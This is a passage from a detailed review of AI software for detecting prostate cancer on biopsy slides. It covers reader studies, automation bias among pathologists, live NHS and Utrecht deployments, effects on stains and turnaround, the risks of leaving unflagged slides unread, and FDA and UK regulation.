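These savings may be overstated. The pathologists always worked without the software first, so they had already seen the cases when they used it. The software also suggested a grade and a tumour length, which would save time even if it didn't help them detect cancer. But they had to use an unfamiliar image viewer in the second round, which may have slowed them down.

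The reference diagnosis was not fully independent either, because it was the diagnosis the four readers agreed on, and where they disagreed, two other pathologists decided while able to see the software's results. With only 39 cancers, the study can't rule out that ordering fewer stains slightly reduced sensitivity.

Other software can help pathologists find more cancers but also lead to more false alarms. According to Innolitics, in a reader study of Galen Second Read, a rival product from Ibex, sensitivity rose by 3.5 points and specificity fell by 3.2. On 2,000 cores, 300 of them with cancer, that would mean about 10 more cancers found and 54 more false alarms.

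### What happens outside the experiment

Nearly half the cancers in the FDA study were no more than 0.5 mm long. The researchers chose them because these are the cancers pathologists overlook, but the choice inflates the average benefit. If the software raised sensitivity by 12.6 percentage points for tiny cancers and 2 points for the rest, the average gain would be 7.3 points with an even mix, but 4.1 points in a laboratory where a fifth of cancers were tiny.

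The pathologists also had one slide per man and no IHC, whereas in practice they would see all his cores and could stain any doubtful gland. The FDA reviewers concluded that the benefit per patient would probably be "substantially lower than 7.3%".

Pathologists may also read slides differently when no patient depends on the answer. They might be quicker to call a doubtful gland cancerous if nobody will operate as a result, or they might search harder because they know someone will check their answers. In the FDA study, about a third of the slides had cancer, so the pathologists had reason to expect it.

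The pathologists also had at most a week to finish, which was too short for them to grow complacent, as a pathologist might after a year without noticing the software fail. Studies of live use can test for this complacency.

### When pathologists follow the software into error

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output even when it is wrong. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, such as diagnosing cancer because the software wrongly flagged benign tissue, from errors of omission, such as missing a cancer because the software didn't flag it. Errors of omission are the greater worry for a screening tool.

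In Raciti and colleagues' 2023 study, 341 readings improved with the software, while 54 went from right or deferred to wrong. In 46 of those 54, the new answer matched an error by the software. The gains outweighed the losses overall, but the software was right on 96% of the slides, and software that was wrong more often would have had more chances to mislead pathologists.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tried to measure automation bias directly. They asked 28 pathology experts, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of breast and bowel cancer, first without software and then, at least two weeks later, with it. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a cut-off used in genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 readings with software (7%), an expert changed a correct answer to a wrong one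 that agreed with the software, while in 29 an expert changed a wrong answer to a correct one.

On average, the experts' estimates were still closer to the truth with the software than without it. Estimates can therefore improve on average even when experts lose more right answers than they gain at the cut-off that matters for the patient.

The 7% is a share of all readings, including those in which the software was right and could not have misled anyone, so the chance of following wrong advice must be higher. But pathologists' estimates of this kind also vary from one day to the next, so some of the 38 experts' reversals would probably have happened without the software.

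Rosbach and colleagues gave the experts only ten seconds per image in half the readings. There were 19 harmful reversals with the time limit and 19 without, but the answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit, compared with 19 without. The experts also relied more on the software when hurried. Those with more years of experience relied on it less.

Estimating a percentage differs from looking for cancer because a pathologist can compromise between two percentages but not between "cancer" and "benign". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, offers some evidence from radiology on choices between categories. It describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced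 radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers invented the suggestions and made the first ten correct to build trust, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real software.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, reports a milder result. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall.

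### Does a missing flag make pathologists miss more?

The closest evidence from pathology is the experiment on throat biopsies in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*. Eight pathologists read 115 slides with and without software, in random order. With the software, their sensitivity for invasive cancer rose from 82.7% to 88.8%, while their specificity barely changed (94.1% to 94.7%).

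The software wrongly labelled six cancers as something less serious, and pathologists using it made the same error in 19 of their 48 readings of those cancers. In five of the 19, the same pathologist had found the cancer without the software. The software may therefore have led pathologists to miss the cancer in about one in ten of the 48 readings, although some of the five errors could be ordinary inconsistency between a pathologist's two readings.

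All six wrong labels came with a low confidence score, which the less experienced pathologists tended to disregard. Showing the score can therefore protect against this error only if pathologists know how to use it.

The FDA's tables contain a little evidence about prostate slides. In eight readings of a cancer slide, a pathologist changed "defer" to "no cancer" after seeing the software's output. The software probably hadn't flagged these slides. It missed only five of the 190 cancers in the full set, four of them ASAP, so the 16 pathologists made 80 readings of slides with missed cancers. If all eight changes were among those 80, the pathologists dropped a justified doubt in about one reading in ten.

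The effect could be larger in a concurrent read. These pathologists had already searched the whole slide and formed a view, so the missing flag could change their minds about something they had noticed but couldn't stop them from noticing it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach et al., 2025) describes a related problem called "false confirmation", in which wrong output reinforces an error the reader was already making. A pathologist who leans towards benign and sees no flag lacks a prompt that might have led her to order a stain.

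To measure the effect properly, researchers would need to show pathologists many unflagged cancers, with a random half of the pathologists seeing the software's output from the start. Paige Prostate missed one cancer in 38 in the 2023 study, so finding 50 misses would take about 1,900 cancers. Researchers could add extra misses to the test set, but pathologists who kept finding cancers the software had failed to flag would soon stop trusting it, and the experiment would no longer show how pathologists behave when they trust it.

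## Using the tool in daily reporting: safety, workload and time

In daily reporting, the pathologist sees the whole case, can order stains, and signs a report that decides a man's treatment. Some laboratories already use AI in this work. *Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* (Deman, Broeckx and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hospital laboratory in Antwerp built a prostate tool into its daily routine. The fullest evidence comes from Articulate Pro, the English study of Paige Prostate. At least two of its three hospitals have kept using the software.

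### The four phases of Articulate Pro

Browning and colleagues introduced the software in stages at hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol. They call the hospitals sites A, B and C but don't say which is which. All 11 pathologists specialised in urological pathology. The researchers collected data for about two years, starting in June 2022.

| Phase | Use of the software | Cases at site A | Site B | Site C |
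|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 303 | 136 | 125 |
| 2 | Second read, pilot | 25 | 13 | 10 |
| 3 | Second read | 250 | 136 | 11 |
| 4 | Concurrent read | 336 | 157 | 111 |

In total there were 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them with the software. In phase 3, the pathologist locked her report before opening the software's output. If the output would change the diagnosis for the whole case, or if its highest grade differed from hers, she had to resolve the difference with a stain or a colleague's opinion. Disagreements between Grade Groups 4 and 5 didn't count. Site C stopped this phase after 11 cases because the data entry and compulsory reviews took too long, so the second-read results come from the 386 cases at sites A and B.

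### What the second read changed

After opening the output, pathologists changed 21 of the 386 reports (5.4%). Nineteen of the changes were to the grade, and only two were to a benign diagnosis. A panel of specialists at each hospital judged that five of the changes, or 1.3% of the 386 reports, could have affected the patient's care:

| Change to the report | Possible effect | What the man had |
|---|---|---|
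| Benign to Grade Group 1 | Surveillance offered | Surveillance |
| Benign to ASAP | Doctors readier to repeat the biopsy | PSA monitoring |
| Grade Group 2 to 3 | Surveillance no longer offered | Surgery |
| Grade Group 3 to 2 | Surveillance became an option | Hormones and radiotherapy |
| Grade Group 3 to 4 | Treatment more likely than watchful waiting | Hormones and radiotherapy |

The first two rows matter most for a screening tool. Pathologists had called 67 cases benign before they opened the output, and they changed two of those diagnoses (3%). One of the two changes was for the man with the tiny focus, which his pathologist had already noticed.

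It is unclear how much the software contributed to the 19 grade changes. Twelve grades went up and seven went down, and ten of the final grades differed from the software's. For two men, the pathologist's first grade was Grade Group 3 and the software's was 4, but the final grade was 2. For another man, the software's grade matched the pathologist's, but the grade went down after a second opinion.

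In these cases the software mainly prompted a second look, which would change some grades whatever the reason for it. When the study's pathologists graded the same cases in a baseline exercise, their kappa was only 0.63. A fairer test would have had colleagues re-read randomly selected cases without the software, to see how many reports changed.

The second looks also took work. The rules required them in 142 of the 386 cases (37%), and pathologists asked for 16 more. There were about eight second looks for each changed report, and 32 for each change that could have affected care.

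Between 70,000 and 100,000 men in the UK have a prostate biopsy each year. Browning and colleagues estimate that using the software nationwide could improve 3,000 to 5,000 of their reports. By the same calculation, about 900 to 1,300 of those changes could affect care. But there were only five such changes in the study, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3%. Non-specialists report most UK biopsies and might benefit more than the specialists in this study did, as generalists did in the FDA study.

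### An earlier live second read

In 2020, Pantanowitz and colleagues reported on a live second read using Ibex software. On 100 consecutive cases from an outside hospital, the software's AUC was 0.991. *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection* gives its sensitivity on those cases as 98.5% and its specificity as 97.3%, but notes that the researchers had first calibrated the software on other slides from the same hospital. The result is therefore a reasonable guide only for a laboratory whose supplier does the same. In Articulate Pro, nobody tuned Paige Prostate to any of the three sites.

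According to UPMC, the Pittsburgh medical centre that provided the outside cases, the software flagged six slides that expert pathologists had not noted. Dhir, one of the researchers, cautioned that this didn't mean the software was better than the experts, who might have seen enough cancer elsewhere in the same man's samples to recommend treatment.

In routine use at another laboratory, the software checked 11,429 slides from 941 cases and raised 560 cancer alerts, about one for every 20 slides. Pathologists ordered extra sections or stains after 51 of the alerts and sought a third opinion after two. By the time of publication, the software had found one missed low-grade cancer. Pathologists in this 2020 study therefore had to consider hundreds of alerts to correct one report. The yield was low in both studies, as one would expect if pathologists seldom overlook cancer.

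### How 59% specificity can go with 91% accuracy

Browning and colleagues also compared the software's flags with the final reports, counting by case and treating both ASAP and cancer as positive. The last two columns here are calculated from their counts.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | NPV | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, phase 3 | 204 of 211 (96.7%) | 23 of 39 (59.0%) | 76.7% | 90.8% | 84.4% |
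| Site B, phase 3 | 106 of 110 (96.4%) | 20 of 26 (76.9%) | 83.3% | 92.6% | 80.9% |
| Site A, phase 4 | 267 of 269 (99.3%) | 60 of 67 (89.6%) | 96.8% | 97.3% | 80.1% |
| Site B, phase 4 | 123 of 123 (100%) | 28 of 34 (82.4%) | 100% | 96.2% | 78.3% |
| Site C, phase 4 | 81 of 85 (95.3%) | 26 of 26 (100%) | 86.7% | 96.4% | 76.6% |

In the first row, the software wrongly flagged 16 of the 39 men whose final report was benign, yet its accuracy was 90.8%. Only 39 of the 250 cases were benign, so specificity had little effect on accuracy. A program that flagged every man would have had a sensitivity of 100% and an accuracy of 84.4%.

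The last two rows have almost the same accuracy but opposite errors. The software raised six false alarms and missed nothing at site B, while at site C it missed four cases of ASAP and raised no false alarms. A laboratory worried about missed lesions would prefer site B's result, and one short of time might prefer site C's.

The published figures don't explain why specificity at site A rose from 59.0% in phase 3 to 89.6% in phase 4, with the same software and the same pathologists. Browning and colleagues think the small number of benign cases is the most likely reason for such variation. That could explain the smaller difference at site B, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as site A's less than once in a thousand times. Pathologists in phase 4 might have accepted some false flags, which would have counted false positives as true positives. But that should have lowered the share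 of benign reports, which was 19.6% in phase 4 compared with 17.8% before the software was introduced.

### What ASAP does to these figures

Fifteen of the software's 17 misses were ASAP, and the other two were cancer. Across both phases, the software flagged 742 of 744 men with cancer (99.7%) and 40 of 55 with ASAP (73%). These counts could be off by one case because the paper's tables differ slightly for site A.

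At site A in phase 3, the negative predictive value (NPV) was 76.7%, meaning that nearly a quarter of the unflagged cases were not benign. All seven of those cases were atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), and the NPV is 100% if they are left out. An unflagged result was therefore reliable evidence against cancer, but weaker evidence that a pathologist would find nothing suspicious.

The final reports are also an imperfect reference, because the pathologists had seen the software's output before signing them. Phase 3 limits this problem for cancers the software missed, since the pathologist had already made a diagnosis before seeing the output. In that phase, the software flagged 291 of 293 men with cancer. Phase 4 lacked this safeguard. At site A, the share of cases reported as ASAP fell from 9.2% in phase 3 to 3.9% in phase 4, and the software's misses fell from seven to two. Pathologists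 who could see that nothing was flagged may have been less inclined to report ASAP, which would have reduced the number of misses counted against the software.

Browning and colleagues suggest a more innocent explanation, which is that the pathologists may have overthought their cases in phase 3 to avoid being proved wrong by the software. The rate before the software was introduced was 5.9%, between the other two rates, so both effects could be real.

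### Stains and turnaround, before and after

Browning and colleagues measured workload by comparing phase 4 with phase 1. Turnaround here is the time from when the laboratory receives the biopsy to when the report is signed.

| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with IHC, phase 1 | 118 of 303 (38.9%) | 35 of 136 (25.7%) | 50 of 125 (40.0%) |
| Cases with IHC, phase 4 | 81 of 336 (24.1%) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 23 of 111 (20.7%) |
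| Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.50 (0.35 to 0.71) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.82) | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.62) |
| Mean turnaround, phase 1 | 163.4 hours | 134.4 hours | 302.7 hours |
| Mean turnaround, phase 4 | 130.6 hours | 140.1 hours | 274.3 hours |
| Adjusted change (95% interval) | −30.1 hours (−40.7 to −19.5) | +6.4 hours (−7.8 to +20.6) | −28.9 hours (−61.1 to +3.4) |

Pathologists ordered IHC in 12 to 19 fewer cases per 100. The odds ratios make this drop look larger than it was. At site C, the odds ratio was 0.33, but the share of cases with IHC fell by about half rather than two-thirds.

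This is the study's most convincing result on workload. The fall occurred at all three hospitals, which started at different times, so a single outside event is an unlikely cause. The pathologists hadn't noticed it. Only one of the eight who answered the final survey agreed that the software might reduce requests for IHC, and six were neutral.

The evidence on turnaround time is weaker. Turnaround clearly fell at site A, where all four pathologists became faster. Site C had a similar fall that could be due to chance, and site B had none. Browning and colleagues point out that site B routinely has a second pathologist check every case before the team meeting and times its reports to that meeting, so faster reading might not shorten turnaround there.

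Fewer stains can't explain all of the 30 hours saved per case on average at site A. Pathologists there avoided IHC in about 15 of every 100 cases. For those 15 to lower the average over all 100 by 30 hours, each would have had to finish about 200 hours sooner, which is longer than the average case took from start to finish. Faster reading can't explain it either, because a case takes only about an hour to read. Most of the saving must have come from shorter waits, and the software is only one possible reason for those.

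### Why a before-and-after comparison is weak

Anything else that changed between phases 1 and 4 could have affected the results. Browning and colleagues report no major changes to laboratory procedures, but at site C, the share of biopsies taken through the skin under local anaesthetic rose from 52% to 86%, and only two of the four pathologists in phase 4 had taken part in phase 1. The researchers adjusted for the final diagnosis but not for these differences.

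The pathologists had also spent months comparing their diagnoses with the software's and discussing the disagreements. This could have made them more confident about doubtful glands even with the software switched off. It would have been useful to check whether turnaround for other kinds of biopsy fell at site A over the same period. If it had, the software would explain less of the fall in prostate biopsy turnaround.

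The comparison hardly reflects software failures, because the study included only cases the software had processed successfully. The researchers excluded only 14 cases for problems with the AI platform, but they didn't record technical faults systematically. A laboratory that depends on the software would have to count the delays these faults cause.

The study's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Examining the impacts of pathologists using the assistance of computer technology* (2022), lists changes to reports and patient management as the main outcome, with time and tests as secondary outcomes. Browning and colleagues nevertheless call the workflow results their most striking. The entry dates from August 2022, about four months after the date it gives for the first enrolment. Paige helped design the study and write the paper but took no part in the analysis.

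The University of Oxford's press release, *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis*, says that patients could get results a day sooner, citing faster reporting in "some centres". On safety, the study found that the share of men diagnosed with cancer did not fall at any of the three sites and rose overall from 71.6% to 74.7%. But the margin of error on that change is about five percentage points either way. If reliance on the software had caused pathologists to miss one cancer in 50, the share would have fallen by about 1.5 points, too little for the study to detect. Browning and colleagues treat the lack of a statistically significant difference as a sign that diagnoses were equivalent, but such a test can't show that.

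### CONFIDENT-P

A trial in Utrecht avoided the problem of changes over time by running both ways of working during the same period. Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, allocated 82 men biweekly to one of two groups. In the control group, pathologists read every slide with an IHC stain. In the other group, they read the H&E slides with Paige Prostate and ordered stains for every slide that looked benign, but for other slides only when they needed them.

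| | Result with the software |
|---|---|
| IHC use per man found to have cancer | 45% lower (95% interval 28% to 61%) |
| IHC use per slide found to have cancer | 59% lower (48% to 71%) |
| Median reading time per H&E slide | 139 seconds, compared with 112 in the control group (*p* = 0.2) |
| Diagnoses made with confidence or high confidence | 80%, compared with 56% |

The saving in stains came to €1,700, or 34 stains at €50 each. It is unclear how much of this the software caused, because the group that had the software was also the only one allowed to skip stains on slides with cancer. Many pathologists could recognise an obvious tumour without a stain or an AI tool. A third group, ordering stains as needed without the software, would have separated the two effects. The result also applies mainly to laboratories that stain everything. The Articulate Pro hospitals, which already stained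 selectively, are a better guide for most other laboratories.

Staining every benign-looking slide was a good safeguard because it could reveal cancers that both the pathologist and the software had missed on H&E. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step*, an earlier paper from the Utrecht hospital, presents this kind of staining as a reference standard that a laboratory can build into its normal work. But Flach and colleagues tested the software only with this safeguard in place, so they did not test using it to stop staining benign slides. With 64 cancer patients in total, the trial was also too small to detect a modest rise in missed cancers. According to a disclosure published by the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), Flach's institution had received research funding from Paige.

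### Which parts of the workload fall

Claims that AI "saves time" often mix up the minutes a pathologist spends looking at slides with turnaround, most of which the case spends waiting. Stains and second opinions use other people's time and add to the wait. Here are the results for Paige Prostate, including the reader experiment in Porto by Eloy and colleagues:

| | Browning and colleagues | Flach and colleagues | Eloy and colleagues |
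|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time per slide | No overall figure | 24% longer, could be chance | 22% shorter |
| Turnaround | Shorter at one site of three | Not reported | Not applicable |
| IHC | Lower at all three sites | Lower | 21% lower |
| Second opinions | 8.3% to 5.7% of cases at one site, could be chance | Not reported | 39% lower |

The fall in IHC use is the only reduction that all three studies found. It is consistent with the retrospective study by Blilie and colleagues, whose software could have avoided 21% to 44% of stains in three laboratories without missing a cancer, although they chose the threshold on the same slides. Second opinions may fall too, but the evidence from daily practice comes from a single site with 44 referred cases. No study has shown in live use that pathologists spend less time reading prostate slides, and in Utrecht they may have spent more. That isn't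 surprising, because they still examine every slide and also have to consider the software's output.

Reviews give much larger figures. Patel and colleagues mention savings of 20% to 25% of pathologists' time at Ohio State University, and up to 65% elsewhere. The 65% figure seems to come from the Brazilian study by da Silva and colleagues. A 2022 review, *Cultivating Clinical Clarity through Computer Vision*, says that Paige Prostate cut the time to diagnosis by 65% on slides from the same 100 men. The software left 379 of their 579 parts unflagged, which is also 65%. The figure therefore looks like an estimate of the time a laboratory would save if pathologists skipped the unflagged parts, not a measurement of how much faster pathologists worked.

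### Leaving unflagged slides unread

Large savings in reading time depend on the strong form of prescreening, in which some cores go unread. With Tool B, pathologists would not read 1,601 of the 2,000 cores, including three with cancer, and the laboratory would save about 13 hours, or about 4.4 hours for each cancer left unread. The estimate assumes half a minute per core. This is close to the reading time in the Utrecht control group, where a slide took 112 seconds and each man had about three slides, or about 28 seconds per core if each man had a dozen cores.

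However, reading all 1,601 cores wouldn't recover all three cancers. They are likely to be small or odd-looking, and a pathologist who has just read several hundred benign cores may miss some of them too. If she found half, 13 hours of reading would recover one or two cancers, or about one every nine hours.

The harm from a missed core also depends on whether the man has cancer in another core. Suppose the 2,000 cores come from 167 men, 100 of whom have cancer, and 20 of those have it in only one core. If Tool B's misses fell at random among the 300 cancerous cores, about one man per 10,000 cores would wrongly get a benign report. But cancers found in only one core tend to be small and hard to detect. If the tool missed 5% of them, one man per 2,000 cores would wrongly get a benign report. For the other misses, the report would understate how many of the man's cores contained cancer, or occasionally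 the cancer's grade.

Articulate Pro gives a rough idea of how this would work with real patients. If the hospitals had left a case unread whenever the software flagged none of its slides, pathologists would have skipped 174 of the 990 cases (18%) in phases 3 and 4 and missed two cancers and 15 cases of ASAP. If 12% to 24% of the men with ASAP had a significant cancer, as the follow-up studies suggest, this would have delayed the diagnosis for two to four more men. Skipping single slides instead of whole cases would save much more reading, because men with cancer also have many benign slides, but Browning and colleagues don't report results by slide.

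The best-known estimate of the benefit is far more favourable. *Effectiveness and Cost-effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-assisted Pathology for Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2024) simulates Swedish men who have a PSA test every four years between the ages of 50 and 74. If pathologists read only the cores that the software flagged, they would read 80% fewer cores. Prostate cancer deaths would rise by no more than 0.03%, and overdiagnosis would fall slightly. If the software cost €10 per case, using it this way would save money.

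Those results depend on the modelled men returning for a PSA test every four years, which gives a missed cancer further chances of being found. A man outside such a programme may have no further tests. The model also assumes systematic biopsies, which contain many benign cores, and its figures for the software's performance come from slides in the same Swedish project that supplied the software's training data. The review *Paradigm shifts in prostate biopsy strategies in the era of precision medicine* notes that such estimates come mainly from retrospective or hypothetical analyses and calls for prospective testing before routine use.

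No prospective trial appears to have left unflagged prostate slides unread. The nearest recent evidence is from breast tissue. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) fixed its thresholds in advance and applied them to new cases. Before surgery, the software ruled out 76.9% of the benign cases at one hospital, with an NPV of 95.3%. The paper describes these cases as "safely excluded", but about one in 21 of the cases ruled out was not benign. For Tool B, the figure is one core in 534. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because one is per case and the other per core, but few laboratories would want to leave one malignant case in every 21 unread.

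The argument for prescreening is strongest where pathologists are scarce. Patel and colleagues expect a workforce shortfall of about 40% by 2030, and waiting weeks for a pathologist to read the slides also delays a cancer diagnosis. Pathologists could spend the time saved on benign cores on difficult ones. If the software missed only the tiny, low-grade cancers that pathologists also tend to miss, few men would be harmed.

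It isn't safe to leave unflagged slides unread, given the high-grade cancers that GleasonAI missed in Norway. A change of scanner or stain could also cause the same error on hundreds of slides before anyone noticed, and nobody would find it if the unflagged slides went unread. The legal position is also unclear. Patel and colleagues describe the rules for fully autonomous diagnosis as underdeveloped and list liability for missed cancers among the open problems. Liegertová and colleagues consider the evidence on prostate pathology stronger for evaluating supervised use than for establishing a general clinical benefit.

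As a compromise, pathologists could skip a man's unflagged cores only after confirming cancer in one of his other cores. They would read every core from the other men, so no man would get a benign report from software alone. In the example with 167 men, the 100 with cancer have 1,200 cores, and Tool B leaves about 850 of them unflagged. Skipping those would save about seven hours, roughly half of what full prescreening would save. The remaining risk is that an unread core contains a higher grade of cancer than the pathologist has already found, which could matter a good deal to a man choosing between surveillance and surgery.

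## Approving the tool and watching for missed cancers afterwards

The FDA has authorised two products for detecting prostate cancer on biopsy slides, and its terms for both require a pathologist to read the slides in the usual way. A laboratory that left unflagged slides unread would be using the product outside those terms.

### The 2021 authorisation

The FDA reviewed Paige Prostate through its De Novo route, which is for low- to moderate-risk devices with no predecessor on the market. The decision created a new device category, so makers of later products with the same purpose can use the 510(k) route, in which they show that their product is substantially equivalent to an authorised one.

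According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced by Innolitics, the pathologist examines the whole slide and decides on a diagnosis before activating the software. If the software finds the slide suspicious, it marks the single most suspicious spot; otherwise, it shows only a message that it did not find the slide suspicious. The pathologist then makes the final diagnosis, using any stains or second opinions she would normally want. These terms cover using the software for a second read, but not during the pathologist's first read.

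The FDA names false negatives and false positives as the two risks to health. Its reviewers expected a wrong benign diagnosis to delay treatment and, in some cases, lead to more illness and death. They still judged the risk minimal relative to the benefit, provided pathologists follow the labelling.

The FDA also counted a cancer as missed if the software flagged the slide but marked the wrong spot. This strict definition suits a product that directs the pathologist to one place on the slide. In a test on 311 cancer slides, the software alone classified nine as benign and flagged another eight but marked the wrong spot. Counting all 17 as false negatives gave a sensitivity of 94.5%, whereas counting only the nine would have given 97.1%.

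### What the special controls require

The US regulation 21 CFR 864.3750, *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology* (eCFR), sets the rules for the whole category. The label must tell pathologists to use the software as an adjunct to a complete standard evaluation of the slide. The maker must describe when the software may fail, such as when image quality is poor, and break down its test results by relevant factors, such as patient characteristics and scanning equipment.

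The maker must also train the software on tissue prepared in different ways and validate it on independent slides that include clinically relevant subgroups. Other required tests measure how consistent the results are across scanners and operators and how well pathologists perform with and without the software.

The regulation requires "appropriate diagnostic accuracy measures" and lists sensitivity, specificity and predictive value among the examples, but it sets no minimum sensitivity. The special controls also don't require anyone to keep measuring missed cancers once the product is in use. Makers must report adverse events under the general rules for medical devices, but they can report a missed cancer only after someone has found it.

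### Galen Second Read

In January 2025 the FDA cleared Ibex Medical Analytics' Galen Second Read, now called Ibex Prostate Detect, using Paige Prostate as the earlier device for comparison. According to the clearance documents (FDA, 2025), the Ibex tool analyses only cases that a pathologist has already called benign, and flags slides for another look. Pathologists may not use it to rule out cancer.

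Innolitics' *Galen™ Second Read™* reproduces the FDA's full summary. One of the two main studies covered 347 men with benign biopsy reports at three sites. The software flagged 573 of the men's 5,941 slides. Expert pathologists re-read all the flagged slides and found cancer or atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP) on 81. They also re-read 1,982 of the 5,368 unflagged slides, taken from randomly selected cases, and found cancer or ASAP on seven.

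If the experts had re-read only the flagged slides, the software would have appeared to miss nothing. Counting the seven missed lesions they found on unflagged slides gives a sensitivity of 81 out of 88, or 92%. But the experts read only 37% of the unflagged slides, so the full set probably contained about 19 missed lesions. That gives a sensitivity of 81 out of 100, matching the 81.0% that the FDA reports (95% interval 69% to 93%).

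That is well below the sensitivities that other studies report, but the comparison understates the software's performance because this study included only lesions that a pathologist had already missed, which excluded the cancers that are easy to detect.

### The 13% and the 99.6%

CAP Today (2025), a trade magazine for pathologists, reported a 13% rate of missed cancers and a positive predictive value of 99.6%, both taken from the company's press statement.

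Experts confirmed a flagged lesion in 46 of the 347 men whose biopsies were first reported as benign, or 13.3%. This figure is not a share of all men who have a biopsy or of all cancers. Suppose 1,000 men have biopsies, pathologists correctly report cancer or ASAP in 650, and 46 of the other 350 have an overlooked lesion. Those 46 are 13% of the men with benign reports, 4.6% of all the men and 6.6% of the 696 men with lesions.

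The numerator includes ASAP as well as cancer, and the FDA summary doesn't give the number of definite cancers. It also leaves out men whose lesions the software missed. Including them raises the estimate to 16.4%. Both figures are far above the combined rate of about 2.4% for cancer and ASAP that Wolters and colleagues estimated. The Ibex study had about 17 slides per man, which gives more chances to find a lesion, and its experts may have called a focus atypical on relatively weak evidence.

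The 99.6% refers to pixels, not patients:

| What the PPV measures | PPV |
|---|---|
| Pixels in the hottest part of the heat map | 99.6% |
| Pixels in the whole heat map | 31.4% |
| Flagged men | 23.0% |
| Flagged slides | 14.1% |

The hottest part of the heat map is almost always cancer, but on average it covers only 23.0% of the cancer on a slide. A pathologist deciding whether to reopen a case needs to know how much of the cancer it covers.

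### Judging a second read by what it adds

A second read helps only with lesions the pathologist has overlooked, so it makes more sense to count the lesions the software adds and the work needed to find them, which PPV reflects. In the Ibex study, pathologists would have reopened 202 cases to find 46 men with lesions, or between four and five cases per man.

A flag's PPV should be compared with the rate of lesions expected by chance. Lesions were found in 23.0% of flagged cases, only a little better than the roughly one man in six expected from reopening cases at random. Flags on individual slides were much more useful, as 14.1% of flagged slides had a lesion, compared with 1.7% of all slides. A pathologist could find about four-fifths of the overlooked lesions by re-reading only the flagged slides, one in ten of the total.

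The PPV also falls when the first pathologist misses fewer lesions. If only 2% of men with benign reports had an overlooked lesion, and the software's per-case sensitivity and specificity stayed at 80.8% and 46.9%, only one in 33 flagged men would have one.

PPV and added detections can't fully replace sensitivity, because neither shows how many lesions were missed. Software that flagged only the ten most obvious slides might have a PPV near 100% and still miss most of the lesions.

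The added detections also depend on whether pathologists accept the flags. In the other main study, 12 pathologists at four sites read 772 slides, with three reading each slide. Without the software, they misread positive slides as benign in 113 of 1,187 readings. With it, they corrected 41 of these misses (36%) but also changed 36 correct benign readings to positive. One pathologist corrected eight of nine misses and added 11 false positives, while two others corrected none of theirs. No reading changed from positive to benign, so sensitivity could only rise and specificity could only fall.

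### Other clearances, and the UK and Europe

In April 2026, RegDataLab's *QPN* still listed Galen Second Read first among the clearances in its category. By then the FDA had authorised only seven algorithms that analyse whole-slide images of any tissue, according to Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026). The FDA (2025) authorised one of them, ArteraAI Prostate, in July 2025, but for estimating prognosis and under a separate regulation.

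Britain and the EU allow more uses of Paige's software than the FDA does. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) reports that Paige's detection module has the UKCA mark for Britain and the CE-IVD mark for the EU, for both second and concurrent reads. Paige's grading module has both marks but no FDA authorisation. The concurrent phase of Articulate Pro therefore used the software in a way its UK mark allows but the FDA's terms do not.

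A regulatory mark doesn't show that a particular hospital can use a product safely. In England, a clinical safety standard called DCB0160 requires NHS organisations to have a safety case when they introduce such software into their health IT systems. Laboratories also seek accreditation under ISO 15189, the international quality standard for medical laboratories. When Jia and colleagues wrote, the Royal College of Pathologists had announced plans for detailed guidelines on evaluating and auditing AI but had not yet produced them.

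### The safety case for one NHS hospital

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given place. Jia and colleagues built one for Paige's software at one of the Articulate Pro hospitals. They mapped the route from biopsy to report and asked at each step what would happen if the software's output were missing, unwanted, late or wrong. They then rated each hazard's probability and severity:

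| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer slide not flagged | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Benign slide flagged | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Correct flag, but the marked spot is benign | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| Map of suspicious tissue omits some of the cancer | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Map includes benign tissue as well as the cancer | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
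| Map marks only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| Output arrives late | Low | Negligible | Minor |

For each hazard, the argument consists of a list of causes and a claim that certain controls deal with them. A cancer could go unflagged either because the model fails to recognise it or because the hospital's systems attach a result to the wrong patient. The controls for model failure are the maker's testing, training for pathologists, instructions that they make the final decision, and IHC. Mix-ups were a concern because this hospital removed patients' identities before sending slides to Paige. Its IT staff built a link unique to each patient to match the results to patients again.

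The structure is useful, particularly for finding hazards like the mix-up, which a maker could hardly foresee. But Jia and colleagues mark the evidence for the controls as "to be developed" and expect it to come from the wider evaluation and the hospital's safety team. They based the probabilities on experience with the software, not on counted errors. Two of the seven authors worked for Paige during the project.

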